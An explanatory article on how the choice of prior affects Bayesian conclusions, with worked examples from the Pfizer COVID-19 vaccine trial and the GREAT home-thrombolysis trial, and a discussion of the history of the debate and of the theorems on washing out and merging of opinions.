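# Prior dependence in Bayesian inference: when the choice of prior matters, and whether it is a weakness

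## What a prior is and how Bayes' theorem weighs it against data

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning from data. A person starts with a probability for each possible answer to a question, then revises those probabilities as data arrive, using a fixed rule called Bayes' theorem. Statisticians use the method to estimate quantities such as the effect of a drug, and philosophers study it as an account of how strongly someone should believe a claim given the evidence.

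A prior is the probability, or spread of probability, that someone gives to a hypothesis or an unknown quantity before taking the data in hand into account. Bayes' theorem does not supply the prior, so somebody has to choose it. Two people who choose different priors can therefore draw different conclusions from the same data, and critics have long called this a defect. The difference usually shrinks to almost nothing when they share plenty of data, which statisticians call washing out, but the prior can almost entirely determine the conclusion when there is very little.

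The data enter Bayes' theorem through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis or each value of the unknown quantity. People often mistake it for the probability of the hypothesis. A fair coin has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but this does not mean that a coin that has just done so has a one in a thousand chance of being fair. Calculating that chance also requires a prior probability that the coin is fair, which would be higher for a coin from someone's pocket than for one from a magician's case.

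Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the probability after taking the data into account. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives much the same definitions. A posterior is usually reported with a credible interval, which the guidance defines as a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability, often 95%.

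### The theorem in two forms

For an unknown quantity, written θ, the theorem is:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)

The vertical bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. We calculate it by multiplying the prior probability of each candidate value of θ by the probability of the data if that value were the true one, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that θ has a certain value and that these data turn up is p(θ) × p(data | θ), and it is also p(data) × p(θ | data). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(data) gives the theorem. Because the prior is multiplied by the likelihood, a value with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever the data.

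When only two hypotheses are in play it is easier to work with odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a blood test comes back positive in 90% of people who have a disease and in 10% of people who do not. A positive result is then 9 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who does not, so its Bayes factor is 9. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, so someone who tests positive has a 9/108, or about 8%, probability of being sick. Counting people gives the same answer, because out of 1,000 people screened, 9 of the 10 who are sick test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy.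 In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 9 to 1, and the probability is 90%. Assuming the test works equally well on both groups, the two probabilities differ only because the priors do.

Further positive tests bring the two probabilities closer. If each new result is independent of the others, a second positive raises the screened person's probability to 45% and the clinic patient's to nearly 99%, and a third raises them to 88% and 99.9%. The clinic patient's odds, however, remain 99 times the screened person's, as they were before any test, because each positive result multiplies both odds by the same number.

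Alan Turing used the odds form for codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where information came in piecemeal. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, recalled that they worked with the logarithms of Bayes factors, which turns multiplication into addition. When Good asked whether this was really Bayes' theorem, Turing replied, "I suppose so," according to Good's account, quoted in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006).

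The Bayes factor can depend on a personal choice of prior, just as the prior odds do. It doesn't in the blood test, because each hypothesis fixes the probability of a positive result, but some hypotheses don't fix the probability of the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10. If the rival to "the coin is fair" is "the coin lands heads 70% of the time", the data favour the rival by a factor of about 2.3. If the rival is only "the coin has some unknown bias", one has to average the likelihood over all the possible biases, and that average requires a prior over the biases. A flat prior spreads probability evenly over a chosen scale, which here is the chance of heads, from 0 to 1. With that prior, the data favour the fair coin by a factor of about 1.3.

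### A prior as earlier data

A prior is defined relative to a particular set of data. Once someone has analysed Monday's data, Monday's posterior is the prior for Tuesday's. We can therefore measure how strong a prior is by treating it as the result of an earlier study and asking how many observations that study would have needed to produce it. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size of the prior. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) describes early methods that applied this idea directly, matching the actual prior to the posterior from a hypothetical earlier sample.

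The arithmetic is simplest for an unknown proportion, such as the share of patients who respond to a treatment. Statisticians often describe the prior with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. If s patients out of n respond, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + n − s) posterior. The new responders simply add to a and the new non-responders to b, just as if the prior had been a record of a responders and b non-responders all along. The effective sample size is a + b. The posterior mean is then a weighted average:

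posterior mean = [(a + b) × prior mean + n × observed proportion] / (a + b + n)

Something similar holds when measurements follow a bell curve around an unknown average. If each measurement has variance σ² and the prior for the average is a bell curve with variance σ²/r, the prior counts as r measurements, and n actual measurements get n/(n + r) of the weight.

*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6. The placebo group could be this small because eight earlier trials had already recorded how often such patients improve on placebo. The simplest version of the prior based on those trials is roughly Beta(6.8, 19.7), which has a mean of 26% and a weight of about 26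 patients.

Suppose 3 of the 6 new placebo patients had improved. Someone starting from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), would estimate the placebo response rate at 50%, with a 95% credible interval from about 18% to 82%. Someone using the historical prior would estimate 30%, with an interval from about 16% to 47%. The second estimate is lower because the 6 new patients carry much less weight than the 26 that the historical prior represents.

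The prior is worth far fewer patients than the 513 given placebo in the eight earlier trials because those trials disagreed, with response rates running from 12% to 37%. A new trial might differ from the old ones as much as they differed from one another, and that uncertainty would remain however many patients the old trials had included. Estimates of how many patients the prior is worth depend on the method. Using a closer approximation to the same prior, a mixture of two Beta curves, Neuenschwander and colleagues got 36 patients by their own method, while two established methods gave 26 and 57. They prefer their method because its patient counts add up. A prior worth 36 patients, followed by data on 6 more, should on average leave a posterior worth 42, and the established methods fail this check.

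Even for the flat prior, the equivalent number of observations depends on how one counts them. By the a + b rule, the prior counts as two observations, one success and one failure. By the method that gives 36, it counts as none if one works with the proportion and as two if one works with the logarithm of the odds.

An effective sample size also does not measure whether the prior and the data agree. If the six new patients had improved at a rate of 26%, the historical prior would have narrowed the interval without changing the estimate. At 50%, it moves the estimate by 20 percentage points, though its nominal weight is the same. For this reason, *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) treats the plain count as nominal and argues that a proper measure must allow for the disagreement. When the observed data are surprising under the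 prior, statisticians call this prior-data conflict.

### The objection and where it came from

Few people object to the prior in the blood-test example, because the 1% and the 50% come from counts of patients that anyone can check. Most scientific questions offer no such count. We can't count what share of theories of gravity are true, for example. In such cases the prior is somebody's judgement. The objection is that if the answer depends on the prior, it depends on the person who chose it, and a scientific result should not depend on who worked it out.

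*Objections to Bayesian statistics* (Gelman, 2008) presents the complaint through an imaginary opponent, though Gelman is himself a Bayesian. "Why should I believe your subjective prior?" the opponent asks. If he did believe it, he could save himself a lot of work by handing over his data and asking for the posterior. He also finds it suspicious that the right prior always turns out to be a convenient distribution such as the Beta. Borrowing a dilemma from the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, he asks why anyone would bother being Bayesian with a weak prior, or collect new data with a strong one. Most real priors fall somewhere in between, and Ehrenberg thought Bayesians avoid the issue in those cases.

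Philosophers call a more general version the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with someone who sees a hundred ravens in a day's fieldwork, all black. Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine whether that person should now be more confident that the next raven will be black, because the prior can affect even the direction in which evidence moves a belief. Under some priors the confidence rises, under others it stays the same or falls, and all of these priors can obey the laws of probability. A fall can be reasonable. For example, someone dealing cards from a full pack should think a black card less likely after a run of black ones.

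The dispute is about as old as the theorem. Richard Price sent Bayes's *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* to the Royal Society after Bayes died, and it appeared in 1763. Bayes wanted to find the chance that an event's underlying probability lay between any two limits, given how many times the event had happened and failed to happen. He imagined throwing a ball on a table to fix an unknown position, then throwing another ball repeatedly and noting only on which side of that position it came to rest. In modern terms, this amounts to a flat prior on the unknown probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method independently in 1774, in a much more general form. He made the posterior proportional to the likelihood, which also means a flat prior, and defended this by appealing to indifference between the possibilities. It was Laplace's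 version that spread, under the name of inverse probability.

Nineteenth-century critics, including George Boole and John Venn, attacked the flat prior. Fienberg argues that working statisticians kept using the method largely because nobody had a systematic alternative. In the 1920s the English statistician Ronald Fisher provided one, a theory of estimation based on the likelihood alone, and in 1925 he declared that inverse probability was "founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected."

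*R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem* (Aldrich, 2008) sets out Fisher's reasons. Fisher held that probability meant frequency in a population, so no amount of sample data could give the true value a probability unless the process that produced that value was known. He also objected that a flat prior is flat only on one scale. A prior that is flat over a proportion between 0 and 1 gives a 50% chance that the proportion is below one half, but a prior that is flat over the square of the proportion, which labels the same possibilities equally well, gives a 25% chance. The two priors disagree, even though ignorance about the proportion should also be ignorance about its square.

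Bayes may have had an answer to the problem of scale. In a note to his essay, he argued that someone who knows nothing about an event has no reason to think any number of successes in n trials more likely than any other. This condition concerns observable counts, so it stays the same when the unknown proportion is expressed on a different scale. Some modern commentators, as Aldrich reports, think this justifies the flat prior in the particular case Bayes was dealing with, but it does not justify flat priors in general.

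Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson extended Fisher's work into the theory of hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, despite his frequent and caustic objections, and some blend of the two approaches soon displaced inverse probability without eliminating it. Harold Jeffreys, who argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s, published a book in 1939 with rules for building priors that express ignorance in the same way on every scale. In Italy, by contrast, Bruno de Finetti treated probability as personal. He showed that someone who thinks the order of a series of observations carries no information is already reasoning as if from a prior over an unknown proportion, even if they never wrote one down. The American statistician L. J. Savage built on de Finetti's ideas in the 1950s, when Bayesian methods revived and took their present name. The word "Bayesian" seems to go back to Fisher, who used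 it in 1950 in notes on his own early papers.

This history produced three camps. Subjective Bayesians, who follow de Finetti and Savage, hold that any prior is permissible so long as a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians, who are closer to Laplace and Jeffreys, hold that a prior must also be free from bias, which in the simplest cases means spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Frequentists put no prior on a hypothesis and judge a method by how often it would err in repeated use. *Against overly restrictive definitions* quotes the statistician Larry Wasserman, who describes their work as "making procedures that have frequency guarantees". In drug regulation, the most important guarantee is a limit on the type I error rate, which is how often a procedure would indicate an effect when there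 is none.

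## A large vaccine trial in which the prior hardly mattered

The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine was Bayesian, and Pfizer fixed the prior in the protocol before anyone saw the results. The data were so one-sided that the choice of prior made almost no difference.

*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which investigators randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or older to two injections, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine or a placebo. Of these, 21,720 received the vaccine and 21,728 the placebo. The investigators counted laboratory-confirmed cases of COVID-19 that began at least seven days after the second dose, and found 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

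Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the rate of illness. The two groups were almost the same size, so the vaccinated group fell ill at about 8/162, or 5%, of the rate in the placebo group. The efficacy was therefore about 95%. Polack and colleagues gave a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%.

### The prior in the protocol

Efficacy is an awkward quantity to put a prior on. It can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit, because a harmful vaccine could multiply the number of cases many times over. Pfizer's statisticians worked instead with θ, the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group, which has to lie between 0 and 1. If the groups are equal in size, the two quantities are related by:

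efficacy = 1 − θ / (1 − θ)

If the vaccine were useless, half of the cases would be among the vaccinated. If its efficacy were 30%, there would be 70 cases among the vaccinated for every 100 on placebo, so the vaccinated would account for 70/170, or about 41%, of all cases.

Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) gives the prior for this share as Beta(0.700102, 1). The plan justifies this choice by saying that the prior's mean of 0.4118, which corresponds to 30% efficacy, "can be considered pessimistic", and that the prior leaves a lot of uncertainty. The prior's 95% interval for efficacy runs from −2,620%, which would mean a vaccine that multiplied cases by 27, to 99.5%. The 30% figure was also a regulatory threshold. Ji and Yuan (2026) explain in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis for the BNT162b2 COVID-19 Vaccine* that the FDA wanted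 an observed efficacy of 50%, with the bottom of the 95% interval above 30%.

Senn (2021), a statistician who works on the design of clinical trials, suspects that the company started from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), noticed that its mean corresponds to zero efficacy, and lowered the first parameter until the mean corresponded to 30%. The six decimal places would then result from rounding the mean to 0.4118, since 0.4118 divided by 0.5882 is 0.700102, while the unrounded mean gives exactly 0.7.

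Senn thinks this prior "clearly does not reflect what anybody believed" about the vaccine. He points out that its median corresponds to an efficacy of 41%, so it isn't really centred on 30%. The prior also implies a 38% probability that the vaccine would increase the number of cases and a 19% probability that its efficacy would exceed 90%, and probably no vaccine researcher held both of those opinions.

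### Updating by adding counts

As with the placebo patients in the secukinumab trial, updating a Beta prior means adding the new counts to its two numbers. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible share θ a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), and the likelihood for s cases in the vaccine group and f in the placebo group is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which adds s to a and f to b.

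For the vaccine trial, this means adding 8 to 0.700102 and 162 to 1, which gives Beta(8.700102, 163). The mean share is 8.7/171.7, or 5.07%. The efficacy is 1 − 8.7/163, or 94.7%.

More than 43,000 people took part in the trial, but only the 170 cases count as observations here. With groups of equal size, the people who stayed well add no information about how the cases divide between vaccine and placebo. A prior worth 100 observations would therefore be strong, even in a trial this large.

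Beta(50, 50) is such a prior, equivalent to having already seen 100 cases split evenly between the groups. Someone who held it would be 95% sure that the efficacy was between about −48% and 33%. The table compares it with Pfizer's prior and the flat one, using the real results and then those of an imaginary trial with about a tenth of the data. Each figure is the efficacy implied by the mean share of cases.

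| Prior on the share of cases | Before any data | 1 case against 16 | 8 cases against 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.700102, 1), Pfizer's | 30% | 90% | 94.7% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0% | 88% | 94.5% |
| Beta(50, 50), strong | 0% | 23% | 73% |

With the real data, the estimates from Pfizer's prior and the flat prior differ by about a fifth of a percentage point. The strong prior gives an estimate 22 points lower, with a 95% credible interval from about 64% to 80%, which doesn't overlap with the published interval. So the prior could have mattered in this trial, but only if someone had started out firmly convinced that the vaccine did little.

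How much the prior matters also depends on the question. At the final analysis, Pfizer required a posterior probability above 98.6% that the efficacy was greater than 30%. With the real data, the vaccine easily meets this standard even under the strong prior, which leaves less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the efficacy is below 30%. Someone who held that prior would disagree with Pfizer about how well the vaccine works but agree that it had met the standard. With 1 case against 16, they would also disagree about whether it had met the standard, because the probability that the efficacy exceeds 30% would be more than 99.9% under Pfizer's prior but only about 30% under the strong prior.

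Ji and Yuan repeated the real analysis with other weak priors, including one with a tenth of the weight of Pfizer's, and with a second model that treats the infection rates in the two groups separately. The average efficacy stayed between 94.6% and 95.0%, and the lower end of the credible interval stayed between 90.3% and 90.9%. They also note that the published figure of 95% is the observed efficacy, calculated without the prior. The prior affected only the credible interval and the posterior probabilities.

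The prior made so little difference that one might wonder why Pfizer used one. Fisher raised a general version of this complaint in 1934, in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion below Senn's article. He found it unclear what a prior contributes to the reasoning if leaving it out would not change the conclusion. Ji and Yuan's answer is that a prior allows direct statements about the vaccine, such as a 98% probability that its efficacy exceeds 90%. A frequentist 95% confidence interval doesn't support such a statement, because the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain the true value if one repeated the trial many times.

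Pfizer's design also met a frequentist standard. The company set its thresholds so that a vaccine with a true efficacy of only 30% would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With 164 cases in total, the vaccine would pass the final test if 53 or fewer were in the vaccine group.

### How fast a difference between priors shrinks

Suppose two people have priors that are each worth k observations but have different means. After n cases, s of them in the vaccine group, each person's posterior mean is (k × prior mean + s) / (k + n). When we subtract one from the other, s cancels:

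gap after the data = k / (k + n) × gap before the data

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. The gap depends on the number of observations, not on their values. It takes k observations to halve the gap and 99k to reduce it to a hundredth.

For example, one person might expect 10% of cases to be in the vaccine group while another expects 90%. If each prior carries as much weight as 2 observed cases, the gap between their estimates falls from 80 percentage points to about 8 after 17 cases and to less than 1 after 170. If each carries as much weight as 100 cases, the gap is still about 68 points after 17 cases and about 30 after 170.

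The rule doesn't hold for priors of unequal strength, where shared data can make people's estimates diverge before they converge. The flat prior and Beta(50, 50) both start with a mean share of 50%. After 1 case against 16, the flat prior gives 11% and the strong one 44%. After 8 against 162, they give 5% and 21%. When two priors have the same mean and the observed share stays constant, the gap is widest when the number of observations equals the square root of the product of the two strengths, which here is about 14 cases. After that it narrows slowly. At the 8-to-162 split, someone with the strong prior would need about 930 cases to reach an estimate of 90% efficacy.

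### Three theorems about washing out

The k/(k + n) rule applies to one convenient family of priors. Three more general results, each with its own conditions, explain why almost any prior tends to lose its influence as data accumulate.

Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman described the first in 1963 and called it stable estimation. It applies to a particular set of data, however small, and gives conditions under which we can replace someone's actual prior with a flat one without changing the posterior much. The data must strongly favour some narrow range of values, and the prior must be nearly constant within that range and not enormously higher anywhere outside it. We can check these conditions without specifying the prior exactly, which makes the result useful in practice.

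In the vaccine trial, the published interval corresponds to a share of cases between about 2.3% and 8.8%. The density of Pfizer's prior varies by a factor of only 1.5 across that range. The density of Beta(50, 50) varies by a factor of more than 10^26 and is far higher outside the range than in it, so that prior fails both conditions.

The second result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, is about what happens as the data grow. The posterior comes to look like a bell curve centred on the value that makes the data most probable, with a width that depends on the data and not on the prior. Bayesian credible intervals then nearly coincide with frequentist confidence intervals. The standard version assumes that:

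- the model of how the data arise is correct and has a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities
- the probability of the data varies smoothly with those quantities, and different values of them lead to different patterns of data
- the true value is not at the very edge of the possible range
- the prior is continuous and greater than zero around the true value.

The theorem holds because the prior's influence shrinks faster than the remaining uncertainty. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the width of the posterior but cuts the effect of the prior to about a quarter. In the vaccine trial, the posterior for the share of cases has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, while swapping Pfizer's prior for the flat one moves the mean by less than 0.2 points. The last condition rules out a prior that puts positive probability on a single exact value. When testing such a point hypothesis,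 more data may not remove the prior's influence.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the third result, on the merging of opinions, in 1962. Suppose two people see the same evidence and update by Bayes' theorem. If they give probability zero to exactly the same events, each is certain that their probabilities for everything still to be observed will become arbitrarily close. The result doesn't require independent observations or a simple statistical model. Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) includes a short proof.

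Two people can fail to meet this condition even if both give some probability to every finite run of heads and tails. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair, and the other has a flat prior over its chance of heads. A flat prior gives probability zero to any single value, including the value of exactly one half to which the first person gives probability 1. If the coin in fact lands heads 60% of the time, the second person's estimate will approach 60%, but the first person's will stay at 50% however many tosses they see.

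Nielsen and his co-author Rush Stewart argue that there is no good reason to think people will satisfy the condition, or that they should. They show that relaxing it even slightly can lead to polarisation, with two people's views moving further apart as they learn from unlimited shared evidence. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, makes a similar argument about scientific communities. Biologists, for instance, disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and he doubts that any large group of scientists agrees on which hypotheses are possible. His examples show that scientists disagree, but not that they give their rivals' hypotheses a probability of zero. If a biologist thinks group selection is 1% likely, evidence for it can still raise that probability.

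### When priors do not wash out

The simplest failure is in the coin example, where a probability that starts at zero stays there. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot considers the natural view that a bias is acceptable as long as its effect disappears in the long run, and a prior of zero fails that test.

Even if more data would eventually wash out a prior, the data available may not be enough. The limit theorems describe what happens as the data grow without end, not how much data it takes for two people to agree. For any fixed set of data, there is a prior strong enough to outweigh it. In the vaccine trial, a prior worth 300 evenly split cases would have kept the estimate below 50%.

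More data also do not help if they are the wrong kind. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) gives the example of tossing a coin to work out whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses may reveal the coin's bias but not its denomination. The vaccine trial had a similar problem in practice. When regulators first authorised the vaccine, there were no data beyond two months after vaccination, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). The 170 cases could outweigh a prior about protection in the first two months, but opinions about protection a year later had to rest largely on other knowledge.

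Convergence can fail in a more surprising way when there are infinitely many unknown quantities, according to results that the statistician David Freedman published in 1963 and Belot summarises. If a process has a finite number of possible outcomes, like a coin or a die, a prior will lead to the true probabilities as long as it gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them, however small. The vaccine trial is of this easy kind, because each case falls in one of two groups. If the number of possible outcomes is infinite, meeting that condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the true one but leads to ever greater confidence in the false one.

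Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed in 1986 that this can happen in a fairly ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is also unknown. Some priors avoid these failures, and statisticians know conditions that guarantee success in many such problems. But they have to choose the prior carefully, because they can't assume the data will correct a poor choice.

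### Belot's charge of immodesty

Savage and others used the theorems about convergence to the truth and merging of opinions to answer the objection that Bayesian inference is too subjective. They argued that people may start with different priors, but the evidence will bring them together. Clark Glymour and John Earman replied that the theorems show only that a Bayesian gives probability 1 to reaching the truth, not that the Bayesian will reach it.

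Nielsen asks what it would take to remove this qualification. He finds that a Bayesian's probabilities are certain to converge only if the prior probabilities of the things they learn do not become arbitrarily small. Ensuring this in advance would require a minimum probability for every possible event. Even ordinary coin tossing violates this very strong requirement, because each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the exact sequence so far. Nielsen suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up the claim to objectivity.

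Belot goes further and argues that the theorems count against the Bayesian account of rationality. He imagines someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Any finite string of digits could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one, so it seems reasonable to have what Belot calls an open-minded prior. Under such a prior, whatever digits have come so far, further digits could raise the probability of "periodic" to at least one half or bring it below one half.

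Some sequences keep such a person from ever settling, because they alternate forever between digits that raise the probability above one half and digits that bring it back below. Belot shows that such sequences are typical in a precise mathematical sense, and illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits. If one player wants the person to fail, that player can always succeed, whatever the other does.

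Belot objects that Bayesians must give their own failure a probability of zero. He doesn't blame them for the failure itself, because every other open-minded method fails on typical sequences too. If someone sees that their prior would fail on a vast range of sequences, it seems sensibly modest to think there is some chance of meeting one of them, but Bayesian rules don't allow this.

Belot considers two ways to avoid the problem. One is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that we are all brains in vats. Belot answers that they are different because observation would eventually rule out every false hypothesis about which sequence is being observed. The other is to forbid open-minded priors. In reply, he gives the example of someone tracking Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, who thinks that its motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic. A chaotic system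 can look periodic for a long time, so it would be odd to insist that some finite set of observations must settle the question for good.

Bayesians can also question whether anybody should expect "typical" sequences. Belot himself points out that a set can be large in his sense and still have a total length of zero on the number line. The player in his game picks digits to cause failure, and unless we have reason to think that nature works the same way, we can't infer from the existence of a winning strategy how probable failure is. This weakens the charge but doesn't fully answer it, because thinking failure unlikely is far from being certain that it won't happen.

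Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that much of the worry goes away if we treat the theorems as idealisations of learning from a large but finite number of observations. In the same year, Brian Weatherson accepted the objection for anyone with a single precise prior, and took it as a reason to represent a person's opinion by a set of priors. Adam Elga argued in 2016 that Bayesians can be as humble as they like if they drop countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. But Nielsen notes that the proofs of the convergence theorems depend on that rule, so a Bayesian who drops it can no longer rely on those proofs to answer critics who say the method is too subjective.

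## A small heart-attack trial in which the prior outweighed the data

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery supplying the heart, and drugs that dissolve the clot work better the sooner a patient gets them. Between 1988 and 1991, family doctors in the Grampian region of Scotland tested whether to give one of these drugs, anistreplase, at home rather than in hospital. The results of the Grampian Region Early Anistreplase Trial (GREAT) appeared in 1992. Of the 163 patients who received the drug at home, 13 (8.0%) died, compared with 23 (15.5%) of the 148 who received it in hospital. Home treatment therefore seemed to cut mortality by 49%.

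In a letter about the trial, *Domiciliary thrombolysis by general practitioners*, Pocock and Spiegelhalter (1992) combined this result with a prior from a senior cardiologist who knew of two published trials and one unpublished one. The cardiologist thought a 15–20% reduction in deaths was highly plausible, and that no benefit and a 40% reduction were both unlikely. The combined analysis put the most likely reduction at about 24%, half of what the trial had observed, with a 95% credible interval from 0% to 43%.

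Pfizer fixed its prior before the vaccine results came in, but Pocock and Spiegelhalter chose theirs after they knew the GREAT results. Bayesian theory allows this. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, quotes the statistician David Cox, who said that a prior describes what the evidence would have been without the data, regardless of when someone works it out. Cox added that there are "considerable dangers" in doing so afterwards. One is that a person who dislikes a result can choose a prior that outweighs it.

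### The precision-weighted average

The calculation puts the prior and the trial on the same scale. Statisticians often compare two death rates by the odds ratio, which here is the odds of dying with home treatment divided by the odds with hospital treatment. A ratio below 1 favours home treatment. Statisticians usually work with the ratio's natural logarithm, because the uncertainty in the logarithm roughly follows a bell curve.

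GREAT's odds ratio was about 0.48 with half a patient added to each count, a common correction for small numbers. Its logarithm is −0.736, with a standard error of 0.362. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth if chance is the only source of error.

If "unlikely" means a 2.5% chance at each end, and a 40% reduction in deaths is treated as an odds ratio of 0.6, the prior can be a bell curve on the log scale with 95% of its area between odds ratios of 0.6 and 1. Its mean is −0.255, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.77, and its standard deviation is 0.130.

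When the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, so is the posterior. The exponents add, as they did for the Beta prior, but here each is a squared distance divided by twice a variance (the square of the standard deviation or standard error). The sum is another expression of the same form, and its peak is at:

posterior mean = (prior mean / prior variance + data mean / data variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / data variance)

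Each mean is weighted by one over its variance, which statisticians call its precision. The posterior's own precision is the sum of the two.

The prior's precision is 1/0.130², or about 59, and the trial's is 1/0.362², or about 7.6. The prior therefore gets 89% of the weight and the trial 11%. The posterior mean is 0.89 × (−0.255) + 0.11 × (−0.736), or about −0.31, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73. At the hospital group's death rate, that is about 24% fewer deaths, the same reduction that Pocock and Spiegelhalter found. The 95% credible interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 0.93. It is narrower than theirs, perhaps because the bell curve represents the cardiologist as more certain than the original prior did.

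The prior gets most of the weight because the cardiologist's opinion was fairly precise and the trial was not. The trial's precision depends mainly on the number of deaths, as it did on the number of cases in the vaccine trial, and GREAT had only 36. Spiegelhalter expresses the information in both the prior and the trial as a number of deaths, by dividing 4 by the variance of each. The trial counts as about 30 deaths and the prior as about 237. With the same death rates, a trial would have needed roughly 2,400 patients to get as much weight as the prior.

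The prior makes the benefit look smaller but more certain. The trial alone, with a flat prior, gives a 98% probability that home treatment reduces deaths and a 55% probability that it at least halves the odds of dying. With the cardiologist's prior, the probability of some benefit rises to more than 99%, while the probability of at least halving the odds falls to about one in a thousand. The trial's result did not seriously conflict with the prior. Allowing for the uncertainty in both, a gap at least this large between them would occur by chance about one time in five.

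### What someone else would have concluded

Spiegelhalter holds that no prior is the correct one, and recommends trying several. These might include a sceptical prior, which treats large effects as improbable, and an enthusiastic one. His sceptical prior is centred on no effect and gives a 5% chance to a benefit as large as the one the investigators designed the trial to detect. His enthusiastic prior is centred on that benefit and gives a 5% chance that the treatment is harmful. The table applies both priors to GREAT, taking the benefit to be a halving of the odds of death.

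| Prior | Odds ratio after the trial | 95% credible interval | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on the log scale | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.97 | 98% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.84 | over 99% |
| Sceptical | 0.65 | 0.38 to 1.12 | 94% |
| The cardiologist's | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.93 | over 99% |

All four people would probably want the drug given at home if it had no drawbacks. But they would disagree about how many lives it saves, which matters to a health service deciding whether to train and equip family doctors to give it.

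The sceptic's interval includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect. Spiegelhalter describes a method by Robert Matthews that works back from a trial's result to the weakest prior centred on no effect that would bring 1 into the posterior interval. For GREAT, almost any such prior is strong enough. The only exceptions are priors wide enough to make a roughly tenfold cut in the odds of death a realistic possibility. The trial on its own should therefore not have persuaded anyone who started out doubtful. The cardiologist's posterior excludes 1 mainly because earlier trials had already made a benefit likely.

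### How the estimate compares with other trials

*Mortality and Prehospital Thrombolysis for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Morrison, Verbeek and colleagues, 2000) combined six randomised trials that compared giving clot-dissolving drugs before and after arrival in hospital. Across 6,434 patients, the odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.98. This estimate is much closer to the posterior of 0.73 than to GREAT's 0.48.

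GREAT's headline figure also includes deaths after patients left hospital, so the comparison is not exact. Counting only deaths in hospital, the home group had 11 and the other group had 17, an odds ratio of 0.56. Combining this with the cardiologist's prior gives 0.75, which is still much closer to 0.83 than 0.56 is.

GREAT was also one of the six trials, but leaving it out moves the pooled odds ratio only from 0.83 to about 0.85. The pooled figure mostly reflects the European Myocardial Infarction Project (EMIP), by far the largest of the six, which had 5,469 of the patients and an odds ratio of 0.86.

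A more serious doubt about the check is that EMIP may have been the unpublished trial the cardiologist knew about, since it finished recruiting in 1992 and was published in 1993. If it was, the prior and the later average rest partly on the same patients, and their agreement is weak evidence of the cardiologist's foresight. The agreement would still show that adding outside evidence gave a better estimate than using GREAT alone.

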